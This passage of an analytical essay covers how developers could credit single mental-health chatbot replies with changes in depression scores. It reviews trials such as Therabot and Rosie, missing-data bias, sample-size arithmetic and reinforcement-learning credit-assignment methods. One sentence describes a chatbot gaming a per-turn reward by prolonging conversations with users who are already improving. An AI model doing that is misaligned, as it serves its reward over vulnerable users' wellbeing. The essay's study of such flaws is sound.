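A change in someone's circumstances can also affect their score. *Observational studies of depression in primary care* describes a study in which patients improved more if their social difficulties eased. Eased social difficulties, a high starting score, more education and having a job together accounted for 33% of the variation in improvement. The high starting score was probably linked to improvement partly because of regression to the mean. In another study, patients did better if they had family support or experienced a "neutralising" event, which offsets an earlier misfortune, such as a new job after a redundancy.

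Changes during other treatment can be as large as those that chatbot developers report. *Prospective study of antidepressant treatment of psychiatric patients with depressive disorders* followed 107 patients whose mean PHQ-9 score fell from 16.0 to 12.2 in eight weeks on medication. *Collaborative care treatment for major depressive disorder* covers about 30,000 patients in programmes that add mental health support to ordinary medical care. Their scores roughly halved, from 21.9 to 11.2 among people with severe depression and from 12.0 to 6.3 among those with moderate depression. Neither set of figures is compared with a control group, so both include natural recovery, but they show how much a chatbot user's score may fall during treatment elsewhere.

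Events unrelated to the chatbot's replies only add noise. Suppose the change in score would have a standard deviation of 6, but one user in ten also has a misfortune that raises their score by 5 points. The misfortunes increase the standard deviation to about 6.2, so a developer would need only around 6% more users to reach the same precision.

An event can cause bias when it changes both a user's scores and the conversation. Suppose some users tell the chatbot that a parent has died, and their scores then rise by 4 points whatever it replies. It offers condolences in 90% of these conversations and asks an open question in the other 10%. A developer who compared all condolences with all other replies would find worse scores after condolences, and might conclude that condolences do harm. Data from more users would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

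The policy-gradient update avoids this mistake on average, because the chatbot chooses between the two replies at random among users who have reported the same news. Let $\theta$ be a parameter that measures how strongly the model leans towards condolences. The gradient of the log probability is $1-0.9=0.1$ when it offers condolences and $-0.9$ when it asks the question. With a reward of −4 relative to the baseline in both cases, the average push on $\theta$ is

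$$0.9\times 0.1\times(-4) \;+\; 0.1\times(-0.9)\times(-4) \;=\; -0.36+0.36 \;=\; 0$$

On average, the frequent small pushes against condolences cancel the rare large pushes in their favour. But among ten bereaved users, there is a 35% chance that nobody gets the question, and then every push is against condolences.

Regression to the mean works in the same way. Replies that suit severely depressed users tend to come before large falls, because those users' scores have further to drop. Comparing those replies with all others would make them look more effective than they are. In policy-gradient training, the difference would act as noise, and the developer can remove much of it with a baseline that depends on the starting score. For the population with a mean of 8, the baseline would be 2.1 points higher for a user who starts at 15 than for one who starts at 8, before accounting for any benefit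 from the chatbot.

This protection depends on the reply being chosen at random, given the conversation so far. If a staff member reads a worrying message and writes the next reply, or a developer trains the chatbot on old transcripts from therapists who could see their patients' faces, the choice of reply may reflect how ill the person was in ways that are missing from the text.

Adjusting for every job and prescription during the programme would remove some of the benefit the developer wants to measure. If the chatbot encourages a user to apply for a job or see a doctor, and the user then improves because of the job or the medication, that improvement is part of the chatbot's effect.

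### What the Therabot trial measured

A randomised control group deals with most of these problems, at least when estimating the effect of the chatbot as a whole. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults through national advertising on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts to talk to the chatbot for four weeks, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts.

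National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the mean changes in PHQ-9 scores at both follow-ups. Subtracting the four-week changes from the eight-week changes shows what happened in each month:

| Period | Fall with Therabot | Fall on waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Next four weeks | 1.80 | 1.59 | 0.21 |
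| All eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Because the researchers assigned people at random, both groups should have had about the same amount of regression to the mean, natural recovery, good and bad luck, and improvement from answering questionnaires. Subtracting the waiting list's average fall in scores from the Therabot group's removes these influences. They accounted for 43% of the fall among Therabot users in the first four weeks and 53% over eight weeks.

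In the second month, the Therabot group improved by another 1.80 points, but the waiting-list group improved by almost as much. If a developer had rewarded that month's replies for the full 1.80 points, nearly all of the reward would have been for change that also happened without Therabot. The gap between the groups did not close, so the first month's benefit lasted.

The 3.5-point difference is also uncertain. If the figures describe the 142 participants with major depressive disorder, split about evenly between the groups, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 5.5 points.

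Subtracting the waiting list's average improvement estimates the chatbot's average effect, but not its effect on a particular user. The standard deviation of the changes was 6.12 points with Therabot and 6.03 on the waiting list, so people's results varied almost as much without the chatbot. A Therabot user whose score fell by 10 points might have improved just as much while waiting. Taking 2.63 points off every user's reward would not help either, because it would lower all the rewards equally. Like the baseline $b$ in the policy-gradient update, it would leave the comparison between replies unchanged.

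### What a waiting list leaves in

The 3.5-point difference includes the effects of the daily prompts, hoping to get better and knowing that someone was paying attention. Participants knew which group they were in, as the National Elf Service points out, and this may have affected their answers. About 27% were already receiving other treatment. Randomisation should have spread these people evenly between the groups, but the groups could still have behaved differently afterwards, for instance if those with Therabot felt more motivated to keep taking their medication.

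Participants also got help from staff, who reviewed Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses. These 28 interventions are few compared with the thousands of messages in the trial, but they probably reached the participants at greatest risk. A training method based only on the chatbot's replies would attribute any improvement the staff caused to the chatbot.

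Being on a waiting list may even slow people's improvement. *Efficacy of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Intervention for Adults With Anxiety and Depression*, a trial of a programme from the meditation company Headspace, asked its control group to keep to their usual routines and promised them the programme after the study. The promise was meant to stop people dropping out, but it also gave them a reason to wait before looking for help elsewhere. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* ran 4,281 meta-analyses with different combinations of trials and methods, and found larger effects when therapies were compared with waiting lists than with usual care or a placebo that provides attention. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, note that the exact causes of this difference are still unclear.

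Comparing two chatbots removes more of these influences. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Comparing either chatbot group with the questionnaire group measures the value of having a chatbot to talk to, and comparing the two chatbot groups measures what the therapeutic design adds.

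Few trials have made the second kind of comparison. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reviewed studies of university students. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations in three comparisons with little or no intervention. They showed no reliable advantage in two comparisons with another conversational program, but the combined interval was wide enough to include a large benefit or considerable harm.

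### Trials that found less, and the reviews

A trial by Norell and colleagues found no mental health benefit from Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about maternal health. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minority groups to Rosie or to a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the Rosie group's adjusted PHQ-9 score was 0.23 points better than the book club group's (95% confidence interval from 1.05 better to 0.59 worse), and its GAD-7 score was 0.10 points worse (0.77 better to 0.96 worse).

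These intervals rule out a benefit of the size found for Therabot, but only for this population and use. Median baseline scores were 3.0 on the PHQ-9 and 2.0 on the GAD-7, so most participants had little room to improve. Members of the book club could also contact study staff, which may have helped them. Therabot's eight-week results don't show whether its advantage would have lasted a year.

In the Rosie trial, participants who used the chatbot more had GAD-7 scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less. Anxious people may have asked more questions, so this difference is not evidence that the replies made people anxious. The investigators had randomised access to Rosie, not the amount of use, and they warned against reading the link as cause and effect.

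Two other trials show that a treated group's improvement can be misleading without a comparison group. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, people waiting for therapy in London improved by an average of 2.62 points with the chatbot Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 46 of the 76 participants remained at the end, so the trial could have missed a real difference of a few points. *Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety with a waiting list. GAD-7 scores in the psychodynamic group improved by 0.71 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the group finished only 0.65 points better than the waiting list, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

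The newest review of generative chatbots combined 20 randomised trials. It found an average reduction in depression of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), according to *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026). That is about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 6. A stricter calculation gave an interval that included zero. The reduction in anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The reviewers judged 14 of the trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

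Reviews that include other kinds of chatbot give larger average benefits for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression across ten studies, but almost none for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports 0.46 from 11 trials, and estimates that the true effect in a new setting could range from a reduction in depression of 1.50 to an increase of 0.58. Many reviews draw on the same trials, as *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* points out, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

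Chatbots have reduced anxiety in some trials. Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* describes a 2026 trial with 995 distressed students, in which a 12-week AI programme reduced anxiety more than either group therapy or a waiting list. Therabot also reduced anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with waiting. Chatbots can probably reduce symptoms in some groups, but a developer can't assume that a new chatbot has any benefit to attribute to individual replies.

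### Missing questionnaires

All these comparisons depend on people answering the final questionnaire. *The effectiveness of specialist cognitive behavioural therapy for functional neurological disorder* reports on a clinic for people with neurological symptoms, such as seizures or weakness, that do not come from structural damage. The mean PHQ-9 score was 13.4 before treatment and 8.2 at the end, but 180 patients completed the first questionnaire and only 53 completed the last. If those 53 started at the overall average and everyone else stayed the same, the mean fall across all 180 was 1.5 points instead of 5.2. If the 53 started with milder depression than the rest, their own scores fell by less than 5.2 points.

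Missing answers can also distort the credit for a particular reply. Suppose two replies have no effect on symptoms, and the chatbot sends each to 100 users at the same point in the conversation. In both groups, 50 users will improve by 4 points and 50 will get worse by 2, so the true average is an improvement of 1 point. Everyone who receives the first reply answers the final questionnaire. The second reply is a brisk instruction to look on the bright side, and 30 of the users who are getting worse find it so irritating that they leave. The average among the 70 who remain is

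$$\frac{50\times 4 + 20\times(-2)}{70} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The irritating reply now seems 1.3 points better than the other one. This false advantage is 65 times as large as the 0.02 points that a useful suggestion might contribute. Choosing between the replies at random does not prevent it, because the users leave after the choice is made.

If the developer can tell from the conversations who was getting worse, they can correct for the users who left. Only 20 of the 50 worsening users answered, so each of their scores can count 2.5 times to represent all 50. This restores the true average of 1 point, but only if the 20 who stayed resemble the 30 who left. The transcripts also may not show who was getting worse, because someone who is becoming depressed may just stop writing without having said anything unusual. Another common method reuses each person's last recorded score, which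 assumes that nothing changed after they left.

People also skip questionnaires for reasons unrelated to their symptoms. Gallagher describes a project at a Philadelphia hospital in which Black patients were more likely than White patients to recommend a text-message service for new mothers, but completed a median of 6 surveys, compared with 12 for White patients. If a developer trained the chatbot only on completed questionnaires, users who answered less often would have less influence on what it learned, even if they liked it more.

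Preventing missing answers is better than correcting for them. Only seven participants withdrew from the Therabot trial, so dropouts are unlikely to explain much of its result. A developer can follow up people who have stopped using the chatbot and pay them the same amount whether or not their symptoms have improved. This can bring in answers from many of the people who left because of its replies.

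## Statistical theory: how many users it takes to credit a policy, a strategy or a reply

Suppose everyone answers the final questionnaire and the chatbot picks its replies at random. This eliminates missing answers and confounding, but users' scores still vary far more than a single reply could change them. How many users would a developer need to detect one reply's effect?

In a simplified version of the running example, the chatbot can make each of its 300 replies either a plain reply or a follow-up on something the user said earlier. Every follow-up has the same effect, and the effects add up. The final PHQ-9 score is 2 points lower after 300 follow-ups than after 300 plain replies, so each follow-up lowers it by 2/300 of a point, or about 0.0067, compared with a plain reply. The falls in users' scores have a standard deviation of 6, close to the figure in the Therabot trial. The developer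 wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% significance test.

### Always or never: crediting the policy

The simplest trial gives half the users a chatbot that always follows up and the other half one that never does. With $n$ users in total, each group's mean has a variance of $\sigma^2/(n/2)$. These variances add when the developer subtracts one mean from the other, so the standard error of the difference is

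$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The test detects a difference if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, so for 80% of them to pass, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting the true difference $\Delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

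$$n = \frac{4(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{4\times 7.84\times 36}{2^2} \approx 282$$

A trial with 282 users is feasible, and not much larger than the Therabot trial. But it measures only the combined effect of all 300 follow-ups.

### A coin flip before every reply: crediting a strategy

To estimate the average effect of one follow-up when the chatbot mixes both kinds of reply, the developer can have the chatbot choose between them by coin flip each time. The developer then fits a line relating each user's fall in score to the number of follow-ups that user received. The slope of the line is the estimate.

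The problem is that 300 coin flips nearly even out. The number of follow-ups per user has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{300\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}\approx 8.7$, so 95% of users get between 133 and 167. Users at opposite ends of that range should differ by only 0.23 points. The number of users needed depends on how much the number of follow-ups varies:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{follow-ups})} = \frac{7.84\times 36}{(2/300)^2\times 75} \approx 85{,}000$$

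Here $\delta$ is the effect of one follow-up. In the always-or-never trial, half the users received 300 follow-ups and half received none, so the number of follow-ups per user had a variance of 22,500. In the coin-flip trial the variance is only 75, so that trial needs 300 times as many users.

Strategies that the chatbot has fewer chances to use are even harder to credit. If it has only 40 opportunities per user to ask an open question, and each question is also worth 0.0067 points, the coin-flip trial needs about 635,000 users. A trial in which each user's chatbot either always or never asks at those opportunities needs about 16,000 users. A developer who only wants to know whether a strategy helps should therefore keep it fixed for each user.

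### Crediting one position in the conversation

The developer can also use the coin-flip data to credit a single position, such as reply 140, by comparing users who got a follow-up there with users who got a plain reply. The groups are about equal in size, as in the always-or-never trial, but the expected difference is 300 times smaller. Because $n$ is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, the developer needs $300^2$ times as many users, about 25 million in total.

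Those 25 million users would be enough to test every position, because the chatbot randomizes each reply separately. But 300 tests at the 5% level would produce about 15 false positives if no reply had any effect. Keeping the chance of any false positive across all 300 tests to 5% would take nearly 70 million users.

The chatbot could also flip its coin less often, for example once per day of use. If it flips $m$ times per user, and each flip decides an equal share of the replies, detecting the average effect takes $282m$ users and detecting the effect of a single share takes $282m^2$. The table uses the 18 days of use that Hull and colleagues reported for Ash.

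| The chatbot flips a coin for | Users needed for the average effect | Users needed to credit one share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole six weeks | 282 | 282 |
| Each fortnight | 850 | 2,500 |
| Each of 18 days | 5,100 | 91,000 |
| Each of 300 replies | 85,000 | 25 million |

Training doesn't require a significant result for every reply, because small errors in many updates can cancel out. But weak evidence brings little improvement. After 85,000 users, the estimated effect at any one position would have the right sign only 56% of the time. If the developer kept whichever kind of reply looked better at each position, the chatbot would gain about 1.13 points over plain replies, compared with 1 point for choosing at random and 2 for always following up. The developer would do much better by combining the positions and concluding that follow-ups help in general.

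### When effects are not equal and additive

**A few decisive replies.** Suppose replies at five positions each improve the score by 0.4 points and replies at the other 295 have no effect. Testing one of the five takes about 7,100 users, or 19,000 if the developer doesn't know which positions matter and has to correct for 300 tests. Both figures are far below 25 million, and also below the 85,000 needed for the average effect, which mixes the five useful positions with 295 useless ones. In practice, decisive moments come at different positions for different users. One user may mention a bereavement at reply 20 and another at reply 250, so the developer has to recognise such moments from the text. If only one user in ten reaches a given moment, the trial has to enrol ten times as many people.

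The effect of one reply can depend on another. Suppose a reply that helps the user plan a walk lowers the score by 0.4 points if the chatbot later asks about the walk, and has no effect otherwise. The reply then lowers the score by an average of 0.2 points if the chatbot asks half the time, and 0.4 if it always asks. Detecting this interaction takes about 28,000 users, but 300 replies form 44,850 pairs, and a developer who searches all of them needs a much stricter test. Replies can also weaken each other. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) gives an example in which two prompts in a row help less than two spread out, because they burden the user.

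**Diminishing returns.** If the first 50 follow-ups produce the entire benefit, the always-or-never trial still measures the full 2 points. But almost everyone in the coin-flip trial gets more than 50, so an extra follow-up makes no difference and the trial can't detect a benefit however many users it has. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of the number of follow-ups, an extra one after about 150 adds 0.0047 points rather than 0.0067, and the coin-flip trial needs twice as many users.

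**Different users.** If half of users live alone, an average benefit of 2 points might be 3 points for them and 1 point for everyone else. Detecting this difference takes four times as many users as detecting the average benefit, or about 1,130 in an always-or-never trial. The multipliers of 300 and 90,000 apply here too.

### The same arithmetic in a policy-gradient update

The policy-gradient update from the first section multiplies every reply's gradient by the same factor $(R-b)$. In this example, suppose one parameter controls how likely the chatbot is to choose a follow-up over a plain reply at a single position. If the two are equally likely, the gradient is $+\tfrac12$ for a follow-up and $-\tfrac12$ for a plain reply. One user's contribution to the update then has a standard deviation of $6\times\tfrac12=3$ and a mean of $0.0067\times\tfrac14\approx 0.0017$. The standard deviation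 is 1,800 times the mean, so it again takes 25 million users for the average to reach 2.8 standard errors.

If one parameter controls all 300 replies, their pushes add up. The average becomes 0.5, while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{300}$, to 52. The noise is then about 104 times the signal, which requires 85,000 users. A language model is somewhere between these cases, because its parameters affect many similar replies at once. How much it benefits depends on whether it treats replies as similar when their effects are similar.

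*From Reasoning to Agentic* gives the general rule that the total variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions times the variance of the reward. It estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with a single turn. It also describes experiments by Wang and colleagues where models trained this way fell into repetitive behaviour because the signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

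If the model follows up only 5% of the time rather than half the time, the number of users needed rises by another factor of 5.3, because so few users receive a follow-up.

### Subtracting what the developer can predict

A developer can reduce the noise by subtracting a prediction of each user's result, called a baseline, from the actual result. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that a fixed baseline does not bias the update, for the same reason that the pushes for and against condolences cancelled earlier. In the example, using the average fall of 2 points as the baseline reduces the mean squared reward from 40 to 36.

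A baseline that depends on the starting score does somewhat better. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, the starting score explains 15% of the variance in the change. Subtracting the predicted change lowers the three sample sizes to about 240, 72,000 and 22 million.

A critic predicts the final result from the whole conversation so far. By week 5, its prediction can take into account the week-4 questionnaire, a new job, or a user's complaint that the exercises are pointless. This leaves less unexplained variation to obscure the effect of a reply late in the programme than of one on the first day.

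*Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) divides the variance into parts that come from what happened before a reply, from the random choice of reply, and from everything afterwards. A critic can remove much of the first part, but it can't remove variance from later events that it can't predict. When the chatbot replies in week 1, for example, nothing in the conversation may suggest that the user will lose their job in week 4.

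Some methods also let the prediction depend on the reply just sent, which removes the second part of the variance. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured the parts in a simulated control task with 100 steps and found that this would help little, because the variance from later events was much larger. For the chatbot, the choice between a follow-up and a plain reply contributes only about 0.00001 to a total variance of 36.

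Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that a developer could use to subtract the effects of later events once they are known. It lets the baseline use information from the future, but to avoid bias, that information must reveal nothing about the action. A parent's death would usually meet this requirement, but a new job would not if the chatbot had encouraged the user to apply.

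Even perfect knowledge of users' lives could reduce the number of users needed only so far. The questionnaire's standard error of measurement, about 2 points in the earlier calculation, leaves an unpredictable variance of 4 in the final score. This is a ninth of 36, so crediting one position would still take 2.8 million users.

### Temporal-difference learning

A critic's predictions can also replace the final score as the source of credit. Suppose the critic predicts a fall of 2.5 points before the chatbot suggests a walk, and 2.6 points after the user agrees to go. Temporal-difference learning credits the suggestion with the 0.1-point difference, without waiting for the questionnaire. Over the conversation, these differences add up to the actual fall minus the first prediction, as long as the actual fall replaces the prediction at the end.

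The critic learns in a similar way. After each exchange, it moves its earlier prediction a little towards the later one, and after the questionnaire it moves its last prediction towards the actual fall. Because each prediction is adjusted towards the next, information about the final score has to pass back through 300 replies. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong prediction can grow exponentially with the delay.

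The alternative is to train every prediction directly on the final score, known as Monte Carlo learning. This avoids the slow correction but exposes each prediction to all the later noise. Generalised advantage estimation lies between the two. If $v_t$ is the prediction before reply $t$, the credit for that reply is

$$\hat A_t = (v_{t+1}-v_t) + \lambda(v_{t+2}-v_{t+1}) + \lambda^2(v_{t+3}-v_{t+2}) + \dots$$

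The credit is only the immediate change in the prediction when $\lambda=0$, and the whole final result minus $v_t$ when $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.95$, a change 100 replies later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so a reply with a slow benefit gets much credit for it only if the critic's prediction reflects that benefit almost immediately.

All this requires the critic's input to include everything that matters for the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) shows that temporal-difference learning fails when two different situations look the same, because the critic averages them. A user who writes "I'm fine" because the week went well and one who writes it to end the conversation may look identical in the transcript. The critic also has to learn from the same noisy scores as everything else. An error of 0.05 points in its estimate is more than seven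 times the value of one follow-up.

Rewarding the predicted outcome itself, instead of the change in it, can lead to worse policies. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, and also prove that advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the usual choice, are suitable rewards for individual steps. A chatbot rewarded at every turn for a high predicted outcome could gain by prolonging conversations with users who were already doing well.

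### RUDDER: sharing out the final score

RUDDER also gives credit for changes in a prediction, but it learns the prediction from complete sequences. Arjona-Medina and colleagues developed it for simple test environments and video games. For a chatbot, it would work like this:

1. Collect finished conversations with their final scores.
2. Train a network that reads each conversation from the beginning and predicts the final fall at every point.
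3. Give each exchange a reward equal to the change in the prediction.
4. Add any difference between the last prediction and the actual fall as an extra reward at the end.
5. Train the chatbot on these rewards.

Suppose the predicted fall in a user's score is 2.5 points until a conversation about sleep, then 2.9 until the end, and the actual fall is 3. The conversation about sleep gets credit for 0.4 points, the correction at the end accounts for 0.1, and the initial prediction accounts for the other 2.5.

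The rewards still add up to the real result, so even a poor predictor leaves the best policy unchanged if the training method counts all later rewards. Judging each reply by its own share alone makes training much faster, but it requires each share to equal, on average, the true change in the expected outcome, so that no reply affects the rewards after it.

A network can predict the final score well and still fail to identify the reply that caused it. If a user writes in week 5 that they now sleep through the night, the network can predict improvement from that message without learning that a fixed bedtime in week 2 helped. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem and address it by giving the network the differences between successive situations, so that later inputs do not repeat the effects of earlier ones. This is easier with video game frames than with conversations,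 because people often repeat good news.

In tests on 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than a standard training method on 32 and finished with higher scores on 29. It also had a clear advantage in four games selected for their delayed rewards. But training each policy took 200 million frames, and according to the paper, the network has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

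*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two simpler ways to divide a score. One gives every action an equal share, and the other estimates individual rewards whose sum fits the total.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues' method predicts the reply from the outcome, rather than the outcome from the reply. If people who improved were no more likely than others to have received a certain reply, that reply gets no credit.

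Suppose the chatbot suggests a walk in 20% of conversations that reach a certain point, and 31% of those users eventually improve by at least 5 points. Among the users who improve, 22% had received the suggestion. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion multiplies the chance of such an improvement by 22/20, or 1.1, which raises it from 31% to 34.1%. For an outcome $R$, the advantage is

$$A(h_t,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid h_t)}{P(a\mid h_t,R)}\right)R \;\middle|\; h_t, a\right]$$

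where $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ is the 20% and $P(a\mid h_t,R)$ is the chance that the chatbot had sent the reply, given the outcome. If $R$ is 1 for an improvement of at least 5 points and 0 otherwise, the formula gives $0.341\times(1-20/22)=0.031$, the same increase of 3.1 percentage points.

The chatbot must sometimes send the reply, and every possible outcome must sometimes follow it, or the formula divides by zero. The hindsight probability must also be accurate. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a network can learn it by supervised training, but does not settle how to do so efficiently from limited data. In the running example, a user who improves by at least 5 points has a 50.03% chance of having received a follow-up at a given position, which the network would have to distinguish from 50%.

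Another version of hindsight credit assignment uses a later situation instead of the final result, and it can fail if that situation doesn't show how the user got there. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tested this version on a task with 100 steps. An early choice led either to a branch where the last action earned the reward or to one where chance decided it. Both branches ended with the same observation, so the method could not separate skill from luck. The same problem arises when two users both finish with a PHQ-9 score of 12, because the score doesn't show how each of them reached it.

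*GraphHCA* (2026) shows that, under strict conditions, hindsight credit for a language-model agent's action simplifies to the logarithm of the chance of success after the action minus the logarithm of that chance before it. The method therefore again measures a change in a prediction. The proof requires that each action lead to only one possible next situation, and that this situation contain everything relevant to success. A software agent that opens a file may come close to meeting these conditions, but a chatbot's suggestion can lead to several situations because the person may accept it, ignore it or take offence.

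Other 2026 methods also depend on tasks that a developer can repeat. In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent takes many turns to answer a question and receives a single reward of 0 or 1. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt, which is coarse, with credit for individual steps, which is noisier, and adjusts the mixture according to how improbable the model's response was. On simulated household and shopping tasks, it had the highest average success rates of the methods compared. A chatbot developer faces the same trade-off between coarse and noisy credit, but gets only one attempt per user.

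### What theory proves about one score per conversation

If actions have additive effects, the developer can estimate each effect from the total score and a count of each action, as *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) does by least squares. Suppose one user receives 100 open questions and 50 activity plans and improves by 2 points, while another receives 50 questions and 100 plans and improves by 2.5. Without noise, these two users are enough to show that each question improves the score by 0.01 points and each plan by 0.02. With noise, the developer needs many more users, and the counts must vary independently. If the chatbot always asked two questions for every plan, the developer could not separate the two effects, however many users there were.

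Efroni and colleagues prove that their algorithms' average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn even from one good-or-bad label per episode, if the labels follow a statistical model of a known form. Both results concern algorithms that deliberately explore uncertain actions. When good actions are hard to find, the number of episodes that plain policy gradients need can grow exponentially with episode length.

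Jia and colleagues conclude that total scores can replace a separate reward for every step when learning from existing data, provided the data cover the relevant situations and actions well enough. Learning from total scores may take more data, but only by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. With 300 replies, such a factor can still make a study infeasible.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a learner with only total scores needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy over $H$ steps. The corresponding lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so withholding the individual rewards multiplies the number needed by $H$. Their hardest case closely resembles the running example, with one situation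 at each step, two possible actions and a single score at the end. The example's sample size grows only as $H^2$ because its noise stays at 6 points, whereas the noise in their case can grow with the number of steps because scores can range from 0 to $H$.

Without additivity, learning can require more trajectories than anyone could collect. Ren and Xie prove that when an outcome is good only if every one of $H$ steps succeeds, learning may require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. For 300 steps, $2^H$ has 91 digits. Depression scores are unlikely to behave this way, since people can improve despite a clumsy reply. But short episodes can also be difficult. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem with a non-linear reward in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features that describe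 an action. With a separate reward for each step, the number of episodes grows only with the square of the number of features.

### Why old conversations mislead an updated chatbot

Because so many users are needed, a developer would like to reuse old conversations after every update, but the updated chatbot behaves differently. For example, if only the new version later asks users about the walks they planned, estimates from the old data will understate the benefit of planning a walk. The new version will also lead users into conversations that the old one rarely or never had.

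The standard correction is to count each old conversation in proportion to how likely the new version would have been to produce the same replies:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{300}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Suppose the old chatbot followed up in 50% of its replies and the new one does so in 60%. Each follow-up multiplies a conversation's weight by 1.2, and each plain reply multiplies it by 0.8. After 300 replies, the average weight is still 1, but a typical conversation has a weight of about 0.002, while a few have weights in the thousands or more. The usual measure of how much information remains is the number of users divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is $1.04^{300}$, or about 130,000, so a million old users would provide about as much information as eight new ones. With a smaller update, from 50% to 55%, the average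 squared weight is only about 20, and a thousand old users provide about as much information as fifty new ones.

Jia and colleagues explain that weights for single steps can be exponentially more stable. A step-level weight combines all the conversations that reach the same situation, whatever path they took. But if the situation includes the entire conversation so far, as it does for a language model, almost no two users reach the same one, and the weight for the last reply is again a product of 300 ratios. Stable weights require a short summary of the conversation, such as recent mood, current topic and last questionnaire score. The summary must keep everything that affects both the choice of reply and the outcome. Qian instead changes only one decision at a time, and warns that weights may become unstable for policies that differ more from the one that produced the data.

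Old transcripts from human therapists also lack a record of how probable each reply was. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that text, actions and outcomes alone may not show whether an action helps or harms. In its example, a hidden coin toss decides the action, and every observed outcome is good. In one possible world, action 1 works for everyone, but action 0 works only for the people who received it. In another, action 0 works for everyone, but action 1 works only for the people who received it. Action 1 is better on average in the first world and worse in the second, but the records are identical. The same problem can arise when a therapist picks a reply after hearing a tremor in the patient's voice, because the tremor influences the reply but doesn't appear in the transcript.

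A developer can cap extreme weights, which reduces noise but introduces bias, or make only small updates. Collecting new conversations after every update avoids the weights, but each round takes six weeks. Because each round needs the scores from the one before, a hundred rounds would take eleven and a half years.

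## Observational studies that link what therapists and chatbots say to symptom change

Therapy services already have transcripts of thousands of conversations, with symptom scores from before and after. A chatbot developer would need years to collect similar data. Researchers have searched these transcripts for things that therapists say more often to people who get better. These studies are observational. Therapists chose which techniques to use, rather than being assigned them at random, so the effect of a technique is confounded with the therapist's reasons for using it.

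### Nearly 15,000 courses of online therapy

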